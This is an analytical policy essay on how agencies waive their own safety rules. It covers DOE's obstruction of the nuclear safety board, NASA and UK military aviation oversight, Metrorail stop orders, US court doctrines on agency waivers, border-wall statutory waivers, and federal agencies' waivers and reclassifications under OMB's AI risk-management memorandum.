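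Restricting the board to rules already in force weakens it further when DOE is rewriting them. The board asked for the secretary's memo on dropping the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, and for draft changes to the worker-radiation rule to match. DOE supplied neither, and it stopped using the system through which the board and DOE's own safety experts had commented on proposed directives. The board can criticise a new rule once DOE has adopted it, but by then contractors may have planned their work around it. The congressional letter of November 2026 about Project Velocity, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, also raises the concern that the revised directives end standardised reporting of incidents and injuries. If so, the board would have less information to review even if DOE shared everything it had.

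The dispute was still going on in late November. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site* (Neugeboren, 2026) lists unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases among the things the board told Congress it couldn't get.

### A board of one

The law calls for five board members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and sets a quorum of three. The board had two members after its former chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025 (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). Acting chairman Thomas Summers's term ended that October, leaving Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, as the only member (Nuclear News, *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*, 2025).

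The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), notes for a briefing on 12 November 2026, criticised the White House for still not having nominated enough members. The association campaigns on nuclear weapons issues and openly criticises DOE, but nobody disputes that the seats are empty.

Congress contributed to the shortage. The act that strengthened the board's access in response to Order 140.1 also stopped members from staying on after their terms in most cases, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) noted. The board now usually loses a member when a term expires unless the president, who is also the energy secretary's boss, acts to fill the seat.

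In October 2025, The Spokesman-Review quoted GAO's warning that after a year without a quorum, the board "would essentially be able to offer only nonbinding advice to DOE." That year ended in January 2026. The secretary could always reject the board's recommendations, but the board stood to lose its power to issue recommendations that required a public answer.

Before he left, Summers tried to limit the damage by delegating some powers to senior staff, including the power to impose reporting requirements, according to the Exchange Monitor. Some DOE officials have given the missing quorum as a reason for not responding, but the board maintains that DOE has a duty to cooperate however many members the board has. By July 2026, DOE had answered three of the reporting requirements that were due or outstanding and had missed several others.

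### Refusing consent

When an overseer has a right of consent, a waiver has no effect until the overseer agrees, so the overseer can block it without having to win a public argument. In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called for such an overseer for the space shuttle, an independent engineering authority that would be the "sole waiver-granting authority for all technical standards". The authority would also own the standards, analyse hazards and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

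This would have stopped shuttle managers who needed to launch on time from waiving requirements for their own hardware, and from avoiding the need for a waiver by deciding that foam strikes were normal.

NASA first adopted something close to the recommendation, an Independent Technical Authority run by its chief engineer, who appointed engineers to control the standards for particular systems and disciplines. An outside task group accepted NASA's plan for the authority in 2005, before the shuttle flew again. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator that year, then replaced it with a looser arrangement that the agency still uses. Engineering, safety and medical specialists now hold "technical authority" over programmes, and their funding doesn't come from the programmes they check. Programme managers remain responsible for the outcome. Disputes between managers and specialists go up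 the chain of command and can end with the administrator.

NASA's engineers can object, but the administrator can overrule them. In June 2006, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor both declared themselves "no-go" for the next flight of Discovery because foam might come off part of the external tank. Administrator Griffin decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely in July.

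A safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right. The important difference from Challenger is that he heard the objections from the two people best placed to make them and took responsibility for overruling them, whereas the officials who approved the 1986 launch didn't know about the O-ring waivers. Still, the administrator answers for both schedule and safety, and the Columbia board had wanted to keep waiver decisions away from anyone with both duties.

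Britain set up a separate regulator for military aircraft after a similar disaster. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case, the document meant to show it was safe to fly, was full of errors. He compared the failures behind the accident with those that led to the loss of Challenger and Columbia, and recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness.

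The Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in 2010. The MAA writes the rules for military flying, inspects the organisations that must follow them and decides on exceptions. It publishes the rules and the procedure for requesting an exception. An organisation that can't comply may propose another way to achieve the same result, which amounts to a variance. Otherwise it can ask for a waiver, which is temporary, or an exemption, which lasts.

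| | NASA's technical authority | UK Military Aviation Authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is independent of whom | Specialists are independent of the programme they check | The regulator is independent of the units that fly and the teams that buy aircraft |
| Who can overrule a refusal within the organisation | The administrator, who also runs the missions | Not the unit or team that applied |
| What both sides have in common | NASA | The Ministry of Defence |

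Whether the MAA's waivers are self-granted depends on who counts as the operator. A squadron has to persuade someone else, as the railroads do, but the ministry as a whole is still waiving its own requirements. This is a real improvement on letting the programme decide, though it gives less protection when the pressure comes from the top of the ministry. A published procedure also does not show how often the regulator refuses, and a regulator that never refused would add little more than paperwork.

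### Ordering a stop

An overseer can refuse consent only when an operator asks for it. The overseer also needs the power to halt an operation if the operator departs from a requirement without asking or continues after its permission has lapsed.

Metrorail, the subway in Washington, DC, acquired such an overseer after its previous one, the Tri-State Oversight Committee, could find fault with it but couldn't force it to act. The federal government took over safety oversight in 2015, after smoke filled a train in a tunnel and a passenger died. Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia then created the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, which can order trains out of service. It took over from the federal government in 2019.

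In October 2021 a train derailed because its wheels had shifted on their axle. The commission ordered every car of that type, the 7000 series, out of service, which removed about 60% of the fleet. In December it let Metrorail return cars to service under a wheel inspection plan. Within two weeks the commission found that Metrorail had run cars that should have failed the inspection, and ordered the whole series out again. The cars did not begin to return until June 2022.

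Metrorail had written the plan, so the commission, an outside regulator, was stopping a public operator that had departed from its own safety requirement. The commission wasn't reversing a formal waiver, since Metrorail had not recorded a decision to make an exception. That distinction matters less to the commission than it would to the DNFSB, because the commission can check the wheels and stop the trains without establishing whether anyone had signed off on an exception.

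The order also left passengers with long waits for months, and some presumably drove instead, which is more dangerous per mile than taking the train. An overseer that counts only the risk on the railway will underestimate these harms. This is a reason to make regulators explain their stop orders and review them regularly, just as operators should have to justify their waivers again.

### Delay, capture and starvation

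Operators object that oversight is slow, and sometimes it is. The NRC Office of the Inspector General, which also audits the DNFSB, found that about half of the reviews the board planned for fiscal years 2019 to 2024 had carried over from earlier years. Some had fallen behind schedule, and the board had not always recorded why. As a result, DOE got some of the board's advice late, but the delays didn't hold DOE up, because the board can't make it wait. The objection is stronger against a body like the MAA, whose agreement an operator may need before it can fly.

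The White House requested $45 million for the DNFSB for fiscal year 2027, after Congress appropriated $42 million for 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026). If an accident costs $10 billion, as in the earlier cost model, $45 million a year is worth spending if it cuts the annual chance of such an accident by at least 0.45 percentage points, or about 1 in 220. A reduction that large is hard to achieve if disasters are already rare. But the board also prevents smaller losses. For example, finding the wrong sprinkler fittings on a drawing is much cheaper than tearing them out of a finished plutonium plant.

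A more serious objection is that an overseer can stop being independent or stop functioning. Some of the DNFSB's troubles came from within the agency, although the usual fear is that the operator will win over its regulator or that a hostile government will cut its funds. In August 2018, three months after Order 140.1, the DNFSB's acting chairman, Bruce Hamilton, planned to cut its full-time staff from 100 to 79. Defense Daily's *DNFSB Member Connery Slams Reorg* reported that Connery was the only member to oppose the plan. GAO noted that earlier assessments had blamed the agency's declining effectiveness largely on dysfunctional relationships among its members, though the agency has since fixed most of the problems they identified.

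The board now lacks members and access to documents more than it lacks money. The administration asked Congress to fund 120 staff for the board, more than it had in 2025, at a time when the board had one member and DOE was refusing to show it documents. An overseer's budget is therefore weak evidence of whether it can do its job. The board still has engineers, but nobody can issue a recommendation based on their findings, and they are losing the information they need to produce findings.

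Congress could make the board harder to disable by letting members serve until someone replaces them, though a president could then leave agreeable members in place for years. It could also let a court or another outside body settle disputes over access, so that DOE doesn't decide for itself what the law entitles the board to see. At present, when DOE refuses access, the board's main response is to tell Congress, which may take years to act, as it did over Order 140.1.

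Under the security order for DOE's new reactors, silence counts as approval, so any request that an overworked or absent official doesn't answer is approved. If an exemption needed the board's consent and silence counted as refusal, vacant seats would hold up DOE's own projects. Emergencies would need a separate route, and the department could blame the board for late projects, but the energy secretary would have a strong reason to ask the president for nominees.

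## What courts can do when an agency waives its own rules

A US court can cancel a waiver and make the agency follow its rule, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could not do even with all its seats filled. But a court can act only if someone sues, and the law limits who may sue and over what. Courts will hold an agency to its formal regulations but are much less willing to enforce internal safety orders. Congress can also bar almost all court review of a waiver, as it did for border walls.

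### Regulations bind the agency that wrote them

Joseph Accardi entered the United States from Canada in 1932 without a visa, and in 1948 he asked the government to suspend his deportation. Congress had left such decisions to the Attorney General, who had delegated them in his own regulations to a Board of Immigration Appeals that he appointed and could dismiss. Accardi claimed that, while his case was pending, the Attorney General circulated a confidential list of a hundred "unsavory characters" he wanted deported. Accardi was on the list, and the board denied his request.

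In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Accardi should have a chance to prove that the Attorney General had dictated the Board of Immigration Appeals' decision in his case. The Court said the Attorney General could not bypass the board or dictate its decision "as long as the regulations remain operative". Lawyers call the principle that an agency must follow its own regulations the Accardi doctrine.

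Justice Robert Jackson dissented because he considered the matter internal to the Attorney General's office. He argued that the Attorney General had created the board and could overrule it, so its decision was legally his, and that nobody had a right to an act of mercy anyway. The majority's view is more useful for controlling waivers. Under that view, if an agency's regulation requires a second official to use independent judgement, the head of the agency can't tell that official what to decide.

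The doctrine applies even to officials with broad powers. Congress had given the Secretary of State absolute discretion to dismiss staff, but the department's regulations required a recommendation from a deputy under secretary first. When a secretary dismissed the diplomat John Service without one, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in *Service v. Dulles* (1957).

Winning such a case may change only the procedure. Accardi got his hearing, but the judge found that the board's members had decided for themselves, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that result in 1955. An agency can also avoid a regulation's requirements by changing it, though it usually has to give the public notice and a chance to comment first.

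Agencies may waive some procedural rules without changing them. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which used to license trucking companies, required a customer supporting a company's application for temporary authority to supply eleven items of information. The Defense Department supported one application without saying when it had tried to find other carriers or fully listing those that had failed or refused to provide the service. The commission granted the authority anyway, and competitors sued.

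In *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the commission. It held that an agency may relax procedural rules it adopted "for the orderly transaction of business before it", unless a challenger shows "substantial prejudice". The competitors had filed 156 printed pages of objections, so the missing details did little to keep them from making their case. The Court distinguished these rules from ones that give individuals important procedural benefits or require an official to exercise independent discretion.

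The Department of Energy's (DOE's) procedure for exempting its nuclear sites has rules of both kinds. A challenger could rely on *Accardi* if a deputy signed an exemption that the regulation reserves for a Secretarial Officer, but DOE could rely on *American Farm Lines* if a field manager forwarded the request a few days late. The *American Farm Lines* exception covers only procedural rules, so it wouldn't let DOE ignore a radiation limit in a regulation.

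### A waiver needs reasons

An agency whose regulations allow waivers is following its own rules when it grants one, but a court can still ask whether it had good enough reasons. The two leading cases concern the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters and mobile-phone networks.

In *WAIT Radio v. FCC* (1969), a Chicago station that could broadcast only in the daytime asked for a waiver to transmit at night with a directional antenna. The FCC refused without properly addressing the station's arguments, and the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, sent the case back. The court reasoned that an agency can govern by general rules partly because waivers provide a safety valve, so it must give a serious request a "hard look". It also warned that an agency needs a standard for granting waivers and can't grant them on a whim. The FCC refused the station again, and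 in 1972 the same court let the refusal stand.

In *Northeast Cellular v. FCC* (1990), the same appeals court struck down a waiver that the FCC had granted. A company had won a lottery for a mobile-phone licence in Portland, Maine, without the proof of financing that the rules required. The FCC waived the requirement, and a rival applicant sued. The court held that an agency must explain why departing from the rule serves the public better than following it. The agency must also say what is special about the case, clearly enough for other applicants to know when they could expect the same treatment.

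Many self-granted waivers would be hard to justify under that standard. When DOE relieved its reactor builders of worker-safety rules, one of the benefits it listed was "enhanced agility", which an agency could claim for almost any waiver. But Northeast Cellular sued because it wanted the licence for itself. When an agency relieves its own operation, there is usually no losing applicant with a financial reason to sue.

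### Why internal safety orders mostly escape

Suppose DOE exempts a nuclear site from an emergency drill required by one of its internal orders. The exemption is a memo signed by the head of the organisation that wanted it. A woman who lives two miles away might not find out about it, and if she does and asks a court to reverse it, she will have trouble getting a ruling.

**The order may not bind DOE in court** because it is an internal directive, not a regulation. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security employee wrongly told a woman that she didn't qualify for benefits and ignored an internal manual's instruction to encourage written applications. The Supreme Court held that the manual had no legal force, so she could not recover the benefits she had missed.

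The cases don't all reach the same result. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Court ruled against the Bureau of Indian Affairs after it refused welfare to a Native American couple under a restriction it had never published, even though its own manual required publication. The neighbour could cite *Ruiz*, but her case differs because she would be objecting to how DOE runs its site, not to the loss of a benefit. Someone challenging a waiver of the Department of Homeland Security's directive on AI would face the same difficulty, because that directive is also an internal policy.

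One decent argument for leaving internal rules to the agency is that penalising every breach could discourage it from writing them. The Supreme Court relied partly on this argument in *United States v. Caceres* (1979), when it let prosecutors use recordings of a man's bribery that tax agents had made without the approval their manual required. A department that could be sued over every safety order might well write fewer or vaguer ones, although orders it can waive at will give neighbours little protection.

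**The exemption may not be a reviewable final action.** *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) defined a final action as one that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The signed memo completes the decision, but DOE could argue that relaxing an internal instruction changed nobody's legal rights. If the neighbour instead sued over the policy allowing such exemptions, a court might tell her to wait until DOE used it. Campaign Legal Center's *SCOTUS Order Granting Stay of States' Injunction* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Supreme Court lifted an injunction against an executive order on postal voting because agencies had not yet issued final regulations to carry it out.

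**The neighbour may lack standing.** She must show a concrete injury that the exemption causes and that a court order would remedy. DOE's failure to follow its order is not enough by itself. A small added risk can sometimes count as an injury. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a case about exemptions for an ozone-depleting pesticide, the appeals court in Washington accepted a lifetime skin-cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000. The environmental group that sued had nearly half a million members, so at that rate two or more of them would probably become ill. A neighbour suing alone cannot make that argument. If DOE never estimated how much the missed drill adds to the risk, she may not have a figure to show the court.

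Each of these problems is smaller if the agency waives a regulation instead. The regulation binds the agency, and excusing someone from it plainly has legal consequences. The neighbour would still need standing, but she could point to a legal protection that DOE had removed. An agency that puts its safety requirements in internal orders therefore avoids most lawsuits over waiving them.

### Waiving laws to build a border wall

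Section 102(c) of the Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act of 1996 gives the Secretary of Homeland Security an unusually broad waiver power. The secretary may waive "all legal requirements" that, in the secretary's "sole discretion", stand in the way of building border barriers and roads quickly. The waiver power originally covered only two environmental laws, but in 2005 Congress extended it to all laws. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is responsible for the construction, so the secretary uses the power to exempt the department's own project.

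On 27 July 2026, Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed a waiver for barriers and roads across the Big Bend and Del Rio sectors of the Texas border (Federal Register document 2026-15096). It covered more than thirty statutes, according to *Administrative Procedure Burden* (2026), from the anonymous blog Federal Limits. These include the Endangered Species Act, the Wilderness Act, and laws protecting historic sites and Native American graves, as well as laws that protect people's health, such as the Clean Water Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. Mullin reserved the right to issue further waivers "from time to time". Earlier that month, on 2 July, DHS had added more laws to a February waiver for Big Bend, according to AILA's *DHS Notice of Determination of Waiver for Construction of Border Wall* (2026).

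Mullin also waived the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by agencies. Section 102(c) had already ruled out most such challenges. Anyone who objects to a waiver has 60 days to sue and may allege only a violation of the Constitution. A plaintiff therefore can't win by showing that the secretary's reasons were inadequate, the kind of argument that succeeded for the rival in *Northeast Cellular*. The losing side can appeal only by asking the Supreme Court to take the case.

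The act limits where DHS may build, because it authorises barriers in "areas of high illegal entry". In the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, DHS described the Del Rio sector as such an area after more than 1.4 million apprehensions there in just under five years. In 2026 it used the same words in the Federal Register for the Big Bend sector, citing over 89,000 apprehensions in five years, about a sixteenth as many.

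A river guide, an environmental group and an organisation that preserves a historic church sued over the Big Bend waivers. They filed on 16 April, 58 days after the first waiver, according to the timeline in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS waives statutory requirements to expedite border wall projects in Big Bend* (2026). The Big Bend sector covers more than a quarter of the border but accounted for only 0.3% to 2.2% of apprehensions each year, according to court filings cited in CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to resume border wall construction*.

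On 2 October, District Judge Kathleen Cardone stopped construction in the Big Bend sector and suspended the waivers (Cantrell, 2026, *Judge halts Big Bend area border wall construction, use of federal waivers*). Cardone reasoned that "high illegal entry" must at least exclude the sector with the lowest rate on the border. She got past the limit on judicial review by treating the plaintiffs' case as a constitutional one. Their case relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they let an agency make decisions of great economic or political importance.

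The Supreme Court paused her order on 9 November, with only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissenting. "There is no such thing as a 'constitutional' major-questions claim," the Court wrote, as quoted in FOX 26 Houston's *Supreme Court allows Big Bend border wall construction to proceed, pauses injunction*. The plaintiffs were really arguing that the secretary had exceeded his statutory powers, and section 102(c) doesn't let a district court hear that argument. The ruling is temporary and didn't settle whether Big Bend is an area of high illegal entry. If the reasoning holds, though, a secretary could apply that label to any part of the border, and a plaintiff could not get a waiver overturned by showing that the label was wrong.

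The Court also considered the cost of delay, which a government official put at nearly $500,000 a day. That is about $19 million over the injunction's 38 days, for a wall project priced at $46 billion according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court OKs border wall construction in Big Bend area of Texas* (2026). Damage to a canyon landscape is harder to reverse, but the Court said Congress had shown "a clear preference for expeditious border construction" over such harms. Congress plainly made that choice for areas of high illegal entry, but the plaintiffs' argument was that Big Bend is not such an area.

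In a separate suit, the development district in Presidio, Texas, claims that the wall would cut through a levee system and increase the risk of flooding. It argues that another statute requires DHS to consult the Army's chief of engineers before altering the levees. Flooding is more obviously a safety problem than the loss of a view, but this claim is also statutory, so it will probably face the same obstacle.

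The church group's suit also makes clearly constitutional arguments, including that Congress handed over too much of its power. District judges have rejected similar challenges to border waivers since 2007.

Public pressure has achieved more than the lawsuits so far. After weeks of criticism from Texas residents and lawmakers of both parties, officials said in May that they no longer planned a wall through Big Bend National Park. Officials paused work in the park in August after photographs of bulldozers there spread online. The government still plans patrol roads and vehicle barriers in the park, and officials might have conceded nothing over a less famous place. People were able to object because the act makes a waiver effective only when it is published, a rule that DOE's exemption procedures lack.

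### The case for broad waiver powers

The law professors David Barron and Todd Rakoff defended laws like section 102(c) in *In Defense of Big Waiver* (2013). They distinguished the familiar small waiver, which deals with an unusual case, from "big waiver", in which Congress lets an agency set aside major parts of a statute. Their main examples were the No Child Left Behind Act, which covers schools, and the Affordable Care Act, which covers health insurance.

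They argued that Congress can pass more detailed laws if it knows that an agency can waive the parts that don't work. Without a waiver power, legislators who can't agree on details may pass nothing, or leave the whole policy to the agency. A detailed law also provides a baseline for judging what the agency does later. And when Congress is too divided to update old statutes, an agency can waive provisions that would obstruct a new programme.

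These are good reasons for Congress to create waiver powers, and the last one fits the border wall well, because dozens of older laws can delay construction and Congress would find it hard to amend each of them. Even Parliament's 1689 settlement allowed dispensations authorised by statute. But Barron and Rakoff were mainly defending the transfer of power from Congress to an agency. Their two main examples don't raise the separate question of whether the agency should be able to use that power to exempt itself.

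| | Health-insurance waivers | Border-construction waivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets relief | A state | DHS |
| Who decides | Federal health and treasury secretaries | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What the decision-maker must find | Coverage will be as comprehensive and affordable, for about as many people, without adding to the federal deficit | The waiver is necessary for quick construction |
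| Time limit | Five years, renewable | None required |
| Grounds for a lawsuit | Ordinary grounds, including inadequate reasons | Constitutional violations only |

To get a health-insurance waiver, a state must persuade federal officials that its residents will be about as well covered as before. The Secretary of Homeland Security can waive requirements without finding that drinking water will stay as safe or that a levee will still hold. The health-insurance test protects people who had no part in the decision, and it would matter even more if the state could grant the waiver itself.

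The baseline argument is also weaker for the border waivers. The waived statutes still show what DHS would otherwise have had to do, but a court can't use them to judge whether the secretary went too far. For an internal safety order, most of the defence doesn't apply. Congress neither wrote the requirement nor authorised the exception, and an agency that finds its own order out of date can revise it without waiting for a divided Congress to act.

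## Waivers in the US government's own use of AI

US agencies must follow safety practices when they use AI for decisions that seriously affect people, but an agency's Chief AI Officer (CAIO) can waive those practices for the agency's own systems. The practices come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. When the main deadline passed on 3 April 2026, agencies had reported almost no waivers. Several had decided their systems fell outside the rules, and others hadn't finished the work.

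### How a Chief AI Officer grants a waiver

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or memorandum M-25-21, sets the rules for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it must also collect feedback from users and the public, and let people appeal to a human. OMB gave agencies a year to meet these requirements and told them to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply.

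Under section 4(a), a CAIO may waive one or more of these practices for a specific application on either of two grounds:

- following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall; or
- following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

A footnote on human oversight suggests a situation where the first ground might apply. Some automatic safety mechanisms have to act immediately, and requiring a person's approval first could allow the harm they are meant to prevent.

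The second ground is much broader. The CAIO must assess the risk of the specific system in its setting, but OMB doesn't limit how much risk the CAIO may accept or require any measures to compensate for it. Even the Department of Energy's (DOE) rule for its nuclear sites, which also leaves a lot to judgement, requires a finding that the risk is not "undue".

OMB is stricter about the procedure around the decision. The CAIO must put the decision in writing, coordinate with other relevant officials and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The CAIO may not delegate any of this. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the CAIO must report its scope, justification and supporting evidence to OMB. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver, or state that it has none.

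An agency may keep some uses of AI out of its public inventory, the yearly list of how it uses AI. If it has granted waivers for any of those uses, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) still requires it to publish how many uses the waivers cover and how many practices it waived for each.

This procedure is better than DOE's by the design choices discussed earlier. DOE's nuclear exemptions can be permanent, and nobody has to publish or count them. The weak point is that the CAIO, whom OMB charges with promoting AI in the agency, also oversees compliance, keeps the inventory and grants the waivers. A CAIO who refuses a waiver may be blocking a system that they encouraged a colleague to buy. The annual certification doesn't fix this, because the CAIO who granted the waiver also renews it.

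No one else has to agree to a waiver. An agency's privacy or civil rights office can object during coordination but can't veto the waiver, and OMB may hear about it only after it takes effect. OMB also isn't a neutral reviewer, since it used the same memorandum to direct agencies to speed up their use of AI. By its terms, the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed because a practice was waived would have trouble enforcing that practice in court.

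### What changed from 2024

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which OMB issued in March 2024 under President Biden. The waiver clause hardly changed, and the two grounds for a waiver are the same. OMB made larger changes to the ways an agency can avoid needing a waiver.

M-24-10 had separate categories for AI that affected safety and AI that affected rights, which OMB has since merged into one called "high-impact". Both memoranda presume that certain uses belong in these categories, and both let an agency decide that a particular use does not. In 2024 the requirements for that decision were nearly as strict as those for a waiver. Only the CAIO could make it, after a documented risk assessment, and the CAIO had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

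Under M-25-21, an "appropriate agency official" can make the decision and notify the CAIO in writing, and the CAIO must show the decision to OMB on request. A table at the end of the memorandum also calls for regular reports of these determinations, but OMB's later reporting guidance provides a procedure only for waivers. OMB therefore kept the waiver procedure strict but made it easier to avoid needing a waiver.

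M-24-10 also let an agency ask OMB for an extension of up to a year if a system couldn't comply in time. That was an ordinary waiver, because OMB could refuse. M-25-21 has no such extension. An agency that needs more time must now stop using the system, grant itself a waiver or take the system outside the rules' scope.

### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. According to its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Energy (DOE) was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. DOE's chief AI officer had waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned from past work. DOE had also listed the tool as not high-impact, so it apparently didn't need the waiver.

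At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, DOE instead reclassified two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant from high-impact to not high-impact, so none of the practices applied to them any longer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with an AI system for managing records. These changes may well be correct, since most of what an office assistant or a records system does has little effect on anyone's rights. But they outnumber the one waiver that FedScoop described, and reclassification is only one of the alternatives to a waiver.

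| Way to avoid a practice | Who decides | What OMB requires | Example from 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiver | The CAIO, who cannot delegate | One of two grounds, a risk assessment, annual certification, a report to OMB and a public summary | Document search tool at Los Alamos |
| Reclassification as not high-impact | An "appropriate agency official" | Written notice to the CAIO and a public summary | EPA's records system |
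| Pilot | The CAIO | Limited scale and duration, and a certification that the pilot may go ahead | Licence plate reader at Immigration and Customs Enforcement |
| Missing the deadline | Nobody | The agency must stop using the system | NASA's one high-impact system |

The last row is the main reason a low number of waivers doesn't show compliance. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed the monitoring as still in development and the independent review as incomplete. The EPA's one deployed high-impact system hadn't met all the requirements either. On those facts, each agency should have stopped using its system or waived the missing practices, but FedScoop didn't report that either agency had done so.

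Other agencies published too little for anyone to judge. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services and Homeland Security hadn't updated their inventories when FedScoop checked. The General Services Administration had published an inventory that didn't sort its uses by risk. A count of published waivers would be zero for each of these agencies, as it would be for an agency that had met every requirement.

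Some agencies do seem to have carried out the required safety practices. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all the required fields for 90 high-impact systems in use, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It withdrew or retired four others. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that didn't comply. These are the agencies' own reports, and most of the fields are multiple-choice questions, such as whether testing has taken place. Still, the absence of waivers at Veterans Affairs is probably better evidence of compliance than the absence of waivers at an agency that published nothing.

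Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach. An increase could be good news if it meant that agencies had started recording exceptions they now make in other ways.

### Human review as a way out of the category

M-25-21 lists uses of AI that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including facial recognition and vehicle tracking by law enforcement, risk assessments of immigrants, and decisions on hiring and firing federal workers. But the presumption applies only if the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an official can avoid the presumption by arguing that the AI merely supports a person who makes the decision.

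The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has often used this argument. Its January 2026 inventory of more than 200 AI uses labeled many systems as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. The label covers some planned uses at Homeland Security Investigations, the department's criminal investigative arm. FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says* reported the stated reasons, which were that the outputs only support decisions and that staff review them before acting.

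Much depends on how an agency describes a tool. In its inventory, DHS says that ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir, helps officers extract information from records such as warrants. Froude described an app that immigration agents use to map "potential deportation targets" in an area, and linked to a report on ELITE. The app Froude described sounds like a basis for choosing whom to arrest, while DHS's description of ELITE sounds like clerical help.

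The investigators have a better case than most for relying on human review. Peter Hatch, a senior official in the unit, explained that their work goes to court, where the other side can demand the AI's inputs and outputs. His staff therefore want tools whose answers they can trace to a source. Courts provide an outside check, but only on cases that reach them. Hatch contrasted his unit with Customs and Border Protection and the Coast Guard, which have special powers to act without probable cause.

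In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) made a similar argument to every agency about hiring. Alder reported that OPM considers AI generally not high-impact when agencies use it to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer or study hiring data. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. That complaint is fair for job announcements, since a person can correct a draft before anyone applies.

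Under OPM's guidance, an agency could use AI to assess job candidates, summarise their applications and recommend some of them without first testing the tool or monitoring it for harm. Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but called this the most striking example in the memo, because the AI would probably strongly influence who got the job.

Under OMB's M-25-21, an AI system can count as high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so human review alone does not exempt it. This makes sense because human oversight is one of the practices OMB requires for high-impact systems. If oversight were enough for an exemption, an agency could adopt that one practice and skip testing, monitoring and appeals.

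OPM tried to avoid that problem by reasoning that the official must independently review the data, evaluate the logic and adopt the result, so that the decision has its own justification. The distinction is sound in principle, but whether it holds depends on what the official does. Suppose an AI tool scores 1,000 applicants and an official carefully reads the top 50 files. The official's judgement may justify the choice among those 50, but the AI alone has rejected the other 950.

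An agency could test the claim by having officials assess a random sample of applications without seeing the AI's scores, then comparing their choices with those made in the usual way. If officials who saw the scores chose quite different people, it would be hard to maintain that the scores merely support their decisions. OMB doesn't require such a test before an agency decides that a use is not high-impact, and according to Alder, neither does OPM.

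Careful review also takes staff. An information-technology official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). OMB requires a CAIO to reassess a waiver if conditions change significantly, but it only permits the CAIO to revisit a reclassification. A system can therefore stay outside the category after the people whose review justified excluding it have left.

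OPM's narrow reading may be right, but OPM has an interest in it because the rule could apply to its own products. OPM plans to add features to USAJOBS, USA Staffing and USA Hire, the hiring systems it provides to other agencies. Agencies will find those features easier to adopt if AI that evaluates applicants is rarely high-impact.

### Downgrades and pilots at DHS

DHS updated its AI inventory in late July 2026, nearly four months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* showed that the inventory had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, and that some of the changes made it harder to tell whether those uses complied.

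Customs and Border Protection had classed a mobile identity tool for travellers as high-impact and described its safeguards. In July it reclassified the tool as "presumed high-impact but determined not", gave no reason and removed the description of its safeguards. DHS did give a reason for downgrading the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers search with facial recognition to detect fraud. It described the database as an advanced search function whose results are not a principal basis for any decision. That may understate the role of a system that can flag someone as a fraud, but outsiders can dispute the stated reason.

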